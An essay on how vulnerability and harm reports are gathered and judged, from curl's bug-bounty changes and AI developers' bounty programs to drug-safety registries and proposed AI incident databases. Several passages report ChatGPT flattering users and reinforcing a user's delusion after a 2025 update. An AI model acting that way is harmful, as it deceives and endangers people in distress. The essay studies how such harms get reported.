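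The curl project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, and the number of reports dropped sharply in February. GitHub's reporting tool lacked features the team wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports. The project went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

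### Better reports, and more of them

The reports came back in greater numbers, and they were better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg put the confirmed rate at about 15 to 16% and the number of reports at about twice that of 2025. In an email of April 18, he gave an average of one report every 20 hours, or about eight a week, compared with two a week in the first half of 2025. If each report took as long to read as before, the team's weekly load would have risen from 3–24 hours to 13–100 hours.

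Valid reports take longer to handle than false ones. Reviewers can drop a false report once they have disproved it, but a valid one still needs a fix, an advisory and a lot of correspondence. Stenberg's slides put the work at hours to days per issue. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

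In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Only customers with a paid support contract still had standing to report a flaw in curl, and no one new bought a contract that month. Stenberg mentioned no emergency in his account of the month, *What the bliss taught us* (2026), though he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. The backlog he feared did not appear either. In his email of August 8, he counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of which described a real flaw of low severity.

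By early September, according to another weekly email, the team had a long queue again, mostly from a single security firm, Aisle. Stenberg reported 22 vulnerabilities awaiting publication with the October release, and the project moved the release forward by a few weeks because one report had revealed "a rather significant flaw". If that report had arrived in July, it would have waited until August. A month without reports may look harmless simply because the rare serious report came at another time.

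In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that the team had yet to see one valid report made with AI help. In *ignore the slop* (October 22, 2026), he wrote that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI, and that invented reports were practically gone. Some still arrived, since his email of August 14 mentions a filer whose AI had badly misled him. But the typical report was accurate, though far too long, and included a working demonstration of the problem.

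On October 26 the project began sending flaws of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker, where anyone can read them and help, while keeping serious ones private. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the volume of reports was the entire reason, and that the main maintainers were close to their limit. Publishing doesn't reduce the work on each report, but it may spread that work over more people. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The team had discussed dismissing the least serious flaws, but the CVE program has an appeals process, so someone else would have cataloged them anyway.

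In November came a reminder of how much the confirmed rate depends on definitions. curl had signed up for OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search open-source code for security problems, and one morning it delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
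| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw it warned of | 1 |

The confirmed rate was 11%, although 91% of the findings identified a real defect. The team had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and the confirmed rate for the same findings would probably have been higher under last year's bar.

### Money or better tools

The February drop in junk reports may have happened because curl stopped paying for reports, but Stenberg's figures can't separate that cause from others. The project changed platforms on the same day it stopped paying, so some filers may not have known where to go. AI models were also improving quickly in those months.

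Comparisons with other programs help a little. Other open-source projects that paid bounties through HackerOne in 2025, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports, so money alone didn't cause the flood. Stenberg doesn't know why curl was hit harder. The high volume since March shows that money wasn't necessary either. But people running some paying programs were still complaining of junk in the spring of 2026, even though their filers had access to the same improved AI tools as curl's.

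Perhaps ending payment drove away people who filed reports on the chance of a reward, while better tools made the remaining reports accurate. Removing a reward can make bad reports rarer, but it is hard to see how it would make an AI-written report correct.

It is clearer that what used up the curl team's time changed from false reports in 2025 to true ones by the middle of 2026. An entry rule designed in 2025 only to keep out false reports would have been addressing the wrong problem within a year.

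Finding flaws has become much cheaper than checking them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

How far this applies to AI developers depends partly on money. curl relies on a handful of people, some of whom have only a few hours a week for it. A company with billions in revenue can hire reviewers, so the volume of reports that justified curl's month off would be a poor excuse for OpenAI or Google to do the same.

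### The wider figures for 2026

The most cited figure comes from HackerOne, whose co-founder Rice reports in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid, the same share as before, which Rice takes as a sign that the increase reflects real vulnerabilities. But a constant share means that invalid reports also grew by 76%, from roughly 20,000 to 35,000 a month. Organizations on the platform fixed only about 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier. HackerOne sells a service for validating reports, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap between reports and fixes, but curl's experience is similar.

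HackerOne later paused the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's researchers. In a statement reposted by longform.social, the company said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. The Node.js project was among the first to lose the funding, but it still accepts reports.

Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bounty, had more trouble with bad reports. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions there more than quadrupled in three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality. But Bugcrowd's original announcement says that its queues grew by more than 334%, and that "a significant portion" of the submissions had thin evidence and looked unverified. A queue can also grow because reviewers fall behind, so the figure doesn't establish that four times as many people filed.

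Bugcrowd also investigated who was responsible. Some accounts belonged to security firms that were apparently training AI systems. The firms submitted vague reports from several accounts and used the reviewers' verdicts to teach the AI what a valid finding looks like, in effect getting free labor from Bugcrowd. Other accounts belonged to beginners who used AI agents without checking the results, and a smaller but growing group ran automated pipelines that produced reports in bulk.

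Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended bug bounty payments and blamed a large number of illegitimate AI-generated reports, without giving a count. It still handles valid reports and credits the people who send them. Techzine reports that the cut-off was April 22, the same day Stenberg described the end of slop at curl.

### What each barrier costs an honest newcomer

Measures against bad reports also burden people who have something true to report but no track record. The mother in Utah is an extreme example because she has one report to make, no account on any platform and no technical training.

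A rate limit would hardly affect her. It restricts prolific filers, who are usually the intended target, but curl's most prolific filer in September was a firm that had found real vulnerabilities. Bugcrowd has since introduced throttling and a CAPTCHA meant to stop automated filing. Neither does much against a patient person with many accounts.

A reporter who isn't filing for money would lose nothing if payment ended. Skilled researchers who live on rewards would lose, including beginners who can't afford to work for free. curl's experience suggests that a channel can do without them more easily than one might expect. According to daniel.haxx.se, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, most of them after payment ended. The bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years. AI tools must account for much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't show what curl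 would have received if it had kept paying.

Bans can punish sincere people, though they seem fair because they follow a bad report. The man whose AI misled him in August lost his access to curl's channel, while a banned spammer can open a new account. Stenberg called bans "a rather toothless threat". When he ended the bounty, he promised to keep publicly ridiculing people who sent slop, which would probably frighten a worried relative more than a spammer.

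Bugcrowd's identity check is better targeted because it applies only to accounts that have sent ten or more invalid reports. Their holders must prove that they are real individuals before sending more. Honest newcomers seldom send that many invalid reports. Checking everyone's identity at the first report would do much more harm, because it would take away anonymity from people who had done nothing wrong.

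Stenberg lists a minimum account age, along with rate limits, among the features he would like. It would stop a spammer from coming back the next day under a new name. But most people open an account on the day they have something to report, while spammers can open theirs in advance. A week's wait matters a great deal if a chatbot is telling someone to stop taking medication, though it makes little difference for a flaw that has been in the code for ten years.

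Bug bounty programs can use reputation to decide who may file, or only whose reports are reviewed first. Bugcrowd uses it to set the order, giving a faster queue to researchers whose past reports were accurate and leaving first-time filers in the ordinary one. This is a form of graded standing, a rule under which anyone may file but some filers get better treatment. The longer the ordinary queue, the more this rule disadvantages newcomers, and if reviewers never reach the end of it, nobody reads newcomers' reports. A strict reputation threshold is worse, because people would need accepted reports before they could file their first. Invitation-only programs avoid this problem only if the organizer finds newcomers by other means.

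People keep suggesting that reporters pay a deposit, which the project would return if the report proved good. Stenberg rejects this because international payments take work to handle and because a deposit would deter some people with real findings. The OSS Scanner results suggest another objection. If curl returned deposits only for confirmed vulnerabilities, people who had reported those 45 findings would have lost 40 deposits, 36 of them for reporting real bugs. Both AI tools and human researchers have difficulty telling bugs from vulnerabilities, so a newcomer would have to risk the deposit on a guess.

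In *Raising the bar*, GitHub asks for a working demonstration of real harm and treats a report that only describes what "could" happen as incomplete. Security researchers can now meet this requirement fairly easily. Stenberg observes that building a demonstration used to be complicated and now takes "a prompt or two". A demonstration still shows that the problem occurs, but it is a weaker sign of effort than it used to be. curl's team now receives working demonstrations of odd combinations of options that no real application would use. The requirement would come close to barring the mother from reporting, because she would have to provoke the chatbot into doing to someone else what it had done to her son.

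Rejecting every report written with AI would be one of the worst measures, although it is the simplest. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* warns that detection produces too many false positives and that some of the best research now uses AI. At curl, the rule would have excluded every recent report. It would suit a channel for alarms about chatbots even less, because many people who file will be chatbot users who ask one to help them write. The channel could instead ask for a short opening paragraph in the person's own words, which Stenberg says a good report contains.

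### Developers' own bounties

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay for some reports about their AI products. Their announcements set out different terms:

| Program | Who may take part | Top reward announced | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (2023, reward raised in 2025) | Anyone | $100,000 | Security flaws in its products and systems |
| OpenAI safety bounty (2026) | Anyone | Varies with severity | Mainly attacks that turn an AI agent against its user, and other abuse |
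| OpenAI biology bounty for GPT-5 (2025) | Accepted applicants | $25,000 | One prompt that defeats the safeguards on all ten test questions |
| Anthropic model-safety bounty (2025) | Invited researchers | $25,000 | Prompts that broadly defeat its safeguards on weapons of mass destruction |
| Google AI bounty (2025) | Anyone | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Attacks that make an AI product leak data or take unauthorized actions |

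The programs open to everyone exclude most harmful content. When OpenAI launched its security bounty, it excluded the content of model responses, reasoning that model safety problems are not separate bugs that a developer can fix directly. Its later safety bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Google excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems and asks users to report them through the product's feedback button. GitHub's rules are similar. If a user gives one of its AI tools untrusted material and the model produces something unexpected, GitHub generally considers that the user's responsibility.

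The restricted programs pay for jailbreaks, but only for a few extreme dangers. The restrictions make sense because a prompt that unlocks instructions for a biological weapon is itself dangerous, and the developer wants to know who is looking for one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a report that a chatbot agrees too readily with people in distress.

Nearly everything these programs pay for involves an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page or writes a prompt to defeat a safeguard. The ChatGPT alarm involved no attacker. Allan Brooks talked to the product as its makers intended, and it reinforced his delusion. Even an invited researcher with an excellent record would have had trouble getting paid for reporting this, so admitting more people to the bounties wouldn't be enough to get such problems reported unless developers also changed what they pay for.

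### Why a harmful output is hard to confirm

Developers have a practical reason for these exclusions. Bounty reviewers have to decide whether each report is right. At curl, they can usually do this by installing the version named in the report and running the demonstration. If the program crashes for them too, the defect is real, however important they think it is.

A language model's output is partly random, so a single test shows little. If a bad behavior appears in 1% of similar conversations, a reviewer who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of missing it, and would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. OpenAI's safety bounty deals with this by requiring attacks on agents to work at least half the time. That is reasonable for attacks, which a criminal would want to be reliable, but it would be a bad rule for harms that ordinary users run into. If a billion people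 each had one conversation a week, a behavior that appeared in one conversation in 10,000 would still reach 100,000 people a week, and a reviewer would need about 30,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it.

A reviewer may be unable to recreate the conversation. Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT went on for three weeks, and the model's replies on the last day depended on the earlier messages. The reviewer would need the transcript, the user's settings, anything the product had saved from earlier chats, and the exact version of the model. Old releases of curl remain available to everyone, but outsiders often can't see which version of a model they used, and the developer may have replaced it by the time anyone reads the report.

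Even if the reviewer sees the same reply, she still has to decide whether it is a flaw. The curl team argues about whether a bug is a security problem, but seldom about whether the program misbehaved. But two careful people can disagree about whether a warm, encouraging message is kindness or flattery. The answer may depend on whether the user is well, which the transcript might not reveal.

Fixes are just as uncertain. A programmer can correct a faulty line in curl and rerun the demonstration. A developer who retrains a model to flatter less has to test it on many conversations, and may find it has become cold toward people who needed encouragement. Someone who reported the flattery could reasonably ask whether it had been fixed and be told only how the percentages had changed.

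Google gave a version of this argument when it left content problems out of its bounty. It said that understanding these problems requires looking for trends across many reports, while a bounty is meant to reward individual researchers promptly. This is a good argument against paying for each complaint about a chatbot's behavior. It also implies that the developer needs many such complaints, including ones that no reviewer could confirm from a single report.

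## What drug-safety registries show about reports from the public

Drug regulators have looked for trends across reports since the 1960s. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs Britain's Yellow Card Scheme, publishes the reports it receives from patients, carers, health professionals and drug companies, according to *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports*.

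### From a suspicion to a signal

If a man hears ringing in his ears a week after starting a new drug, he or his doctor can file a report that names the drug, describes the reaction and gives whatever dates and doses they have. Specialists call this spontaneous reporting because no researcher asked for the report. Staff then code the reaction with a standard medical dictionary, so that "ringing in my ears" and "tinnitus" count as the same event.

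A single report may hold clues about what caused a symptom. Reviewers consider the timing, whether the symptom faded when the patient stopped taking the drug, whether it returned when the patient resumed, and what else could explain it (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*). These clues seldom establish the cause, so analysts also search the whole database for drugs and reactions that are reported together unusually often. Such a pair is a signal. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Sienkiewicz, Burzyńska and colleagues, 2021) quotes a definition of a signal as information that suggests a new causal link strongly enough to be worth checking. Researchers then check the link with other kinds of study, and the regulator may change the drug's label if the link holds up.

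One common way to find signals is the reporting odds ratio. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of ringing in the ears | Reports of any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 100,000 |

The ratio is (a/b)/(c/d), or (20/400)/(1,000/100,000), which is 0.05/0.01 = 5. A ratio of 1 would mean that ringing is no more common among reports on drug X than among reports on other drugs.

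Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. With these counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.2 to 7.9. If there were only 2 reports of ringing with drug X and 40 of other reactions, the ratio would still be 5, but the interval would run from 1.2 to 21.

Most of the reports in this table have nothing to do with drug X or with ears, but analysts use them to work out the normal level to compare drug X with. The reviewers of a bug bounty would count such reports as noise. In an AI version of the table, even the FTC complaint about a sick puppy would be useful as one of the ChatGPT reports in cell b.

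The reports don't include how many people took drug X, so a ratio of 5 doesn't mean that the drug makes ringing five times as likely. The 20 reports would give the same ratio whether 2,000 patients took the drug and one in 100 reported ringing, or 2 million took it and one in 100,000 did.

The ratio can also change while the danger stays the same. If newspapers wrote that drug X causes nausea and 1,600 more patients reported nausea, b would rise to 2,000 and the ratio for ringing would fall to 1. The signal would disappear even though just as many people had ringing ears.

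The same care is needed with real ratios, such as those Marni, Simoens and colleagues (2025) calculated for mouth inflammation in the US drug-safety database in *Disproportionality Analysis of Oral Toxicities Associated with PI3K/AKT/mTOR Pathway Inhibitors*. Among four cancer drugs, everolimus had the highest ratio (30.7) and capivasertib the lowest (3.1). Biology might explain the gap, but US regulators approved capivasertib only in late 2023, and its ratio rests on 13 reports. Its label also covered mouth inflammation from the start, which may have made doctors less inclined to report it.

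### What changed when patients could file

Many countries once took drug-safety reports only from health professionals. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have accepted them from patients since the 1960s, according to *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* (Berrewaerts, Delbecque and colleagues, 2016). Britain opened its scheme to patients in October 2005, and in July 2012 EU law gave patients in every member state the right to report.

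The British change allowed an unusually direct comparison between reports from patients and reports from professionals. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) examined all the reports that both groups filed in the first two years.

| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
| Included a reaction that the MHRA classes as serious | 58.3% | 58.8% |
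| Said the reaction put someone in hospital | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Said the reaction caused a death | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Median length of the description | 45 words | 15 words |
| Median delay before reporting | 104 days | 28 days |
| Signals from this group's reports alone | 649 | 1,939 |

Patients' reports included serious reactions about as often as professionals' did. Some of the difference in deaths between the two groups' reports is unavoidable, because a relative has to file when the patient has died. The figure for patients' delay is less certain than the others, because more than 60% of their reports lacked the information needed to calculate it.

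Patients and professionals mostly reported different things. Only 10.6% of drug-reaction combinations appeared in both sets of reports. In a sample read more closely, 47% of patients described how the reaction had affected their lives, compared with 12% of professionals. Some of the most striking accounts involved drugs that act on the brain, and described confusion, panic, suicidal thoughts and electric-shock sensations. A doctor can easily miss such effects if the patient doesn't mention them, so these accounts are especially relevant to alarms about chatbots and mental health.

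When Avery and colleagues pooled the two sets of reports, they gained 508 signals and lost 186 that the professionals' reports had produced alone. Avery's *Evaluation of patient reporting to the Yellow Card System* puts the losses at 9.6% of the professionals' signals. (His slides describe the 508 as new compared with the professionals' reports, while the published summary describes them as new compared with either group's.) Signals can disappear because the added reports change the background, as happened with the ringing in the invented example. For serious reactions not yet listed in the official product information, pooling added 47 signals and removed eight.

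These are statistical signals, not proven harms. Avery and colleagues recommended a long-term study of how often patients' reports lead to regulatory action. Without one, it's hard to know how many of the 508 were worth having or how many of the 186 were a real loss. But regulators can get both sets of signals by running the calculation once on the professionals' reports and once on the pool, provided the form asks who is filing. An AI registry could likewise accept reports from everyone, record what kind of filer each person is, and use the analysis to find out whose reports are more useful.

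### Which reports arrive incomplete

Dedefo and colleagues checked whether members of the public leave out facts that reviewers need, using 17,897 reports from 2014 to 2023 on three classes of diabetes drugs. The table gives the average share of basic fields that each group of reporters filled in.

| Who sent the report to the regulator | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 82% | 80% |
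| Health professionals | 82% | 82% |
| Drug companies | 57% | 69% |

The fields covered simple facts such as age, sex, dose and outcome. Neither country's public data included the time between taking the drug and the reaction, which matters most for judging cause. Professionals' reports are probably slightly better for that purpose. In a Dutch study that Dedefo and colleagues cite, 54% of patients' reports and 63% of professionals' reports had enough clinical information to assess the cause.

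The companies' poor results are more surprising. When a patient or doctor reports a reaction to the manufacturer, the law requires the manufacturer to pass the report on to the regulator. Details can get lost in that step, or the company may never have received them. The EU's AI Act similarly relies on companies to pass on reports of serious incidents, and the drug figures are a reason to let users also report directly to the regulator.

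Reports that omit a patient's age or sex can delay the discovery of who is most at risk. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and discussed it as a general problem. Later analysis of reports to VAERS, the US registry for vaccines, helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that analysts could have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by group from the start. This requires reports that give the patient's age and sex, and in the British diabetes data half of the companies' reports had no age.

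### Why a quiet channel proves little

To estimate how much a registry misses, researchers search intensively for side effects in a hospital or general practice, then count how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The median was still 85% among studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

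The middle half of the estimates of underreporting ran from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 60 reports would stand for anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 cases, so an analyst can't calculate the number of people harmed by multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor.

A legal duty to report doesn't solve underreporting. Swiss doctors and pharmacists must report serious or previously unknown drug reactions, but 48% of the 1,108 surveyed in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026) had never reported one. Although 90% rejected the idea that reporting is pointless, 43% found it time-consuming, and more than half wanted clearer guidance on which reactions to report. About 45% said they had never suspected or diagnosed a side effect, so some had not reported because they had not recognized one.

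Cancer specialists in Britain often see side effects, but 46% of those who had filed a report before told Thorne and colleagues that they didn't report every serious event involving established medicines. The most common reason was difficulty deciding what to report.

The public reported even less. In January 2009, more than three years after patients gained the right to file reports, only 8.5% of 2,028 British adults surveyed had heard of the Yellow Card Scheme. About a quarter had experienced a side effect. According to Avery's slides, 85% of these people told a health professional, but fewer than 1% reported it to the scheme. Under the old rule, the MHRA could have learned of these side effects only through professionals, who report a small fraction of what they see.

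A restricted channel can receive few reports because its members don't file them. Suppose OpenAI accepted alarms about delusions only from accredited researchers and received none for a month. There may have been no problem, or the researchers may have been testing something else, lacked time to write it up, or been unsure that flattery was worth reporting. Anyone judging the channel would need to know how many problems its members saw as well as how many they reported.

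Patients can also make little use of a reporting system that is open to them. *Comparison of Patient Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Systems in Nine Selected Countries* (Worakunphanich, Youngkong and colleagues, 2022) found that patients could report online in all nine. Between 2015 and 2019, patients filed 58% of reports in the Netherlands and at least 14% in the four other Western countries, although Canada's count includes some from lawyers. In Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Thailand, the share was below 0.2%. The countries with more patient reports tended to advertise their schemes, work with patient groups and send feedback. They also tended to have older schemes and fewer reports per staff member, so it's hard to say which of these factors mattered most.

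Publicity also makes reports harder to interpret. Berrewaerts and colleagues describe how patients' reports about statins, which lower cholesterol, rose for a time after a Dutch television program about the drugs, while professionals' reports stayed level. A widely shared story about a chatbot could easily have the same effect on an AI registry, so analysts would need to check whether the product or the publicity caused a sudden rise in reports.

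### How far the method transfers to AI

The lack of an exposure count is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. Analysts can often compare drug reports with sales or prescription figures from another source. AI developers know how many people use each model and for what, but they publish little of this information. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw incident counts can't show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used, and recommends estimating exposure and harm separately.

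The reporting odds ratio avoids part of this problem because it compares shares of reports, so it can be calculated without the number of users. But it needs reports on other products for comparison, and a developer's own form usually covers only that developer's products. A shared registry would include those reports, but it would still have to allow for differences between users. People confide in companion chatbots far more than in coding assistants, so delusions would make up a larger share of the companion's reports even if both models responded equally badly to the same confession.

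Frequent model updates are another difficulty. If ChatGPT users took as long to report as British patients did, half of their reports on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have come in August or later, long after OpenAI had withdrawn it. Late reports can still be useful if analysts can match them to a version. The sample incident form by Sidhu and colleagues marks the model's name and version with asterisks, but users often can't see the version. They could more easily give the date and time of the conversation, which the developer could use to look up the version.

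Dated reports would make one kind of analysis easier than it is for drugs, because a developer could use its own reports to compare each version with the one before. If 30 of the 300 reports about conversations in the week after an update described flattery, compared with 50 of 2,500 about earlier conversations, the odds ratio would be (30/270)/(50/2,450), or about 5.4. News coverage of the update could still inflate this ratio.

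There is no agreed list of AI harms like the medical dictionary used for drug reports. One family might report a delusion, another might write that the chatbot called their son a prophet, and a third might call the problem addiction. If staff file these under three headings, each heading could have too few reports to stand out. Drug researchers have this problem even with a standard dictionary. For alpelisib, one of the cancer drugs that Marni and colleagues studied, a search for the single term "stomatitis" found 362 reports, while a search for a broader set of terms for mouth problems found 694. An AI registry should therefore keep filers' own words. Language models can help sort free text, as Dai and colleagues suggest, and analysts could regroup old reports once a new harm has a name.

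Cause is harder to test. In the sample of Yellow Card reports, 26% of patients wrote that the reaction had improved when they stopped the drug, and 7% wrote that it had come back when they restarted. The mother in Utah could watch whether her son got better after he stopped using ChatGPT. But if he began treatment in the same week, she couldn't tell which change had helped, and it would be reckless to have him start again as a test. His illness might also have come first and led him to spend more time with ChatGPT.

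Reviewers of AI reports have one advantage over drug regulators, who can't rerun a patient's reaction. With the transcript and the right version of the model, a developer can run the same conversation hundreds of times, then run it again on the new version. These tests show what the model tends to write, but they don't establish how its words affected the person who read them.

The company usually has that transcript. Users may have a copy, but an outside registry would have little beyond what filers send it. Dai and colleagues see a trade-off in who runs a reporting system. The developer has the fullest information and can fix the model, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outside organization can bring public or legal pressure but can't see the logs.

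Reports and logs would work best together. A developer could use public reports to learn which pattern to look for, then search its logs to estimate how common it is. This would give the exposure count that drug registries lack. Anthropic, for example, has a system called Clio that groups Claude conversations by what people use the model for. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's estimate unless the developer let somebody check it.

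### Registries for AI, existing and proposed

The AI Incident Database launched in November 2020 as a public collection of harms and near harms from AI. Within two years, its review queue had filled with reports that didn't meet its entry criteria. In response, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defined two more categories. An "issue" is a warning that an incident is likely unless someone acts, similar to a hazard. A "variant" is an incident that involves the same system and causes as one already in the database and results in similar harms. Variants are the closest equivalent in the database to a drug registry's count of reports, since a hundred families reporting the same problem could each add one.

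Dai and colleagues point out, however, that most of the database's entries come from the news. Their example is an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, where the harm came from how the police used the system, not how it performed. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its cases by scraping news headlines from around the world. A harm usually has to interest a journalist before it appears in either collection. The Utah complaint became public because Gizmodo asked for the FTC's files, and many similar complaints presumably never become news.

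Social media partly filled this gap in April 2025, when so many users posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery that OpenAI noticed within days. Dai and colleagues think this worked because the problem affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Accounts of severe delusions appeared on Reddit at about the same time, but they led to no comparably decisive response. Some of these cases had been developing for weeks, so the update behind the flattery could not fully explain them. The underlying problem was more complicated, but Dai and colleagues also suspect that individual stories were less persuasive than a feed full of identical complaints.

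Independent databases also lack support from the industry and governments, according to Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. These RAND researchers studied nine safety-critical industries, and eight of them had reporting systems besides independent databases. Besides who reports, who receives the reports and what type of incident they concern, their framework for AI has five design choices:

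- the goal, which may be to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable;
- how far the danger has developed, from a hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who can learn the filer's identity;
- what the recipient does afterward.

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or punishment affects many of the other choices in its design. Few systems are meant for both, because people who fear a fine tend not to volunteer their mistakes. American aviation addresses this by having NASA run its voluntary reporting system, since NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

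Wei and Heim also favor taking reports from many groups when knowledge of a harm is scattered. Reports about pesticides in the United States come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, laboratories and others, since no single group sees the whole problem. For AI, Wei and Heim suggest several channels could each serve a different group. The small overlap between patients' and professionals' reports in Britain supports this suggestion, as long as somebody combines the results.

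Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford propose requiring developers to report only a short, clearly defined list of severe events, while users and business customers could report anything else voluntarily. They favor a short list because broad requirements bury agencies in minor reports. The list can't include a harm that nobody has thought of yet, so voluntary reports would have to catch problems like the one behind the ChatGPT alarm. They would also send reports to existing agencies where possible, such as the Food and Drug Administration for AI in medical devices. That is efficient for a faulty scanner but less helpful for a general chatbot that one person uses for homework and another for companionship.

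Other American proposals leave room for reports from the public. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with a standard set of fields. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, asks Congress for a voluntary national hub. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests matching the amount of required documentation to the severity of the incident. That makes sense for companies, but applying it to the public would require the most paperwork from families reporting the most serious incidents.

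Aggregated individual reporting, from Dai and colleagues, is the proposal closest to a drug registry. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. For example, if reports showed that a new version of ChatGPT was dangerously flattering, OpenAI might return to the previous version. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

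Dai and colleagues compare two American registries to explain why it matters to look for patterns across reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond, so people get answers. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns. Analysts at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for patterns from the start and have discovered side effects that way.

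An analyst who tests incoming reports every week at the usual 5% threshold will eventually find an alarming pattern by chance. For a registry meant to detect discrimination, such as a bank's loan algorithm rejecting one group too often, Dai and colleagues use a sequential test. It keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit however often the analyst looks. They also have to assume that groups don't differ too much in how readily they report. The drug evidence suggests that this assumption needs checking, because patients and professionals differed in what they reported and how quickly.

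In this system, the "affected population" has standing, and the administrator decides who that includes. Dai and colleagues say it could include the families of ChatGPT users, so the mother in Utah would have standing. Steven Adler probably would not, because he only read another man's transcript. Dai and colleagues say such a system should probably also include an ordinary channel for reporting flaws, which he could use.

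Finding a pattern in reports doesn't oblige anyone to fix the problem. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that the recommendation algorithm was disproportionately responsible for these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded in public but never said whether it had changed anything as a result. Unlike the Yellow Card Scheme, which a regulator has backed for about sixty years, outside projects like Mozilla's often depend on grants, and Dai and colleagues note that many close.

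## Filers with something to gain

Comparing counts of reports works best if people file for much the same reasons whatever the product. Strategic filing, for gains such as damages in court, a rival's lost customers or a fall in a share price, undermines the comparison. It takes four forms:

- False reports. A competitor could invent a transcript in which ChatGPT tells a patient to stop taking his medication.
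- True reports, timed or multiplied for advantage. An investor could find a real flaw, bet against the company and publish on the day that suits the bet. A litigant could send one case through five channels.
- Mass campaigns. A law firm or a pressure group could ask thousands of people to report one harm from one product. Every report may be honest, but the total then reflects the recruiting as well as the harm.
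- Withheld reports. The study-help firm's silence about a flaw would be one example.

### Bone death and an HIV drug

Drug regulators have long dealt with mass campaigns, because American law firms recruit patients for lawsuits and many of those patients' cases end up in the US drug-safety database. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million reports in that database for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone that has lost its blood supply. They excluded jaw cases, which have different causes. They found 47 drugs that passed all four statistical tests required to count as a signal.

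One of them was tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that is the subject of mass litigation over bone and kidney injuries. Its reporting odds ratio was 157.9, compared with 8.1 for prednisone, a steroid of a type well known to cause bone death. Lawyers had filed 5,937 of the 7,027 tenofovir cases (84.5%), and health professionals had filed 148. In the health professionals' reports alone, tenofovir's ratio was 6.33.

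Qi and colleagues then tried several filters on the whole set of signals:

| Reports kept | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All | 47 |
| All except those under the lawyer code | 46 |
| Health professionals' only | 35 |
| All except consumers' | 32 |

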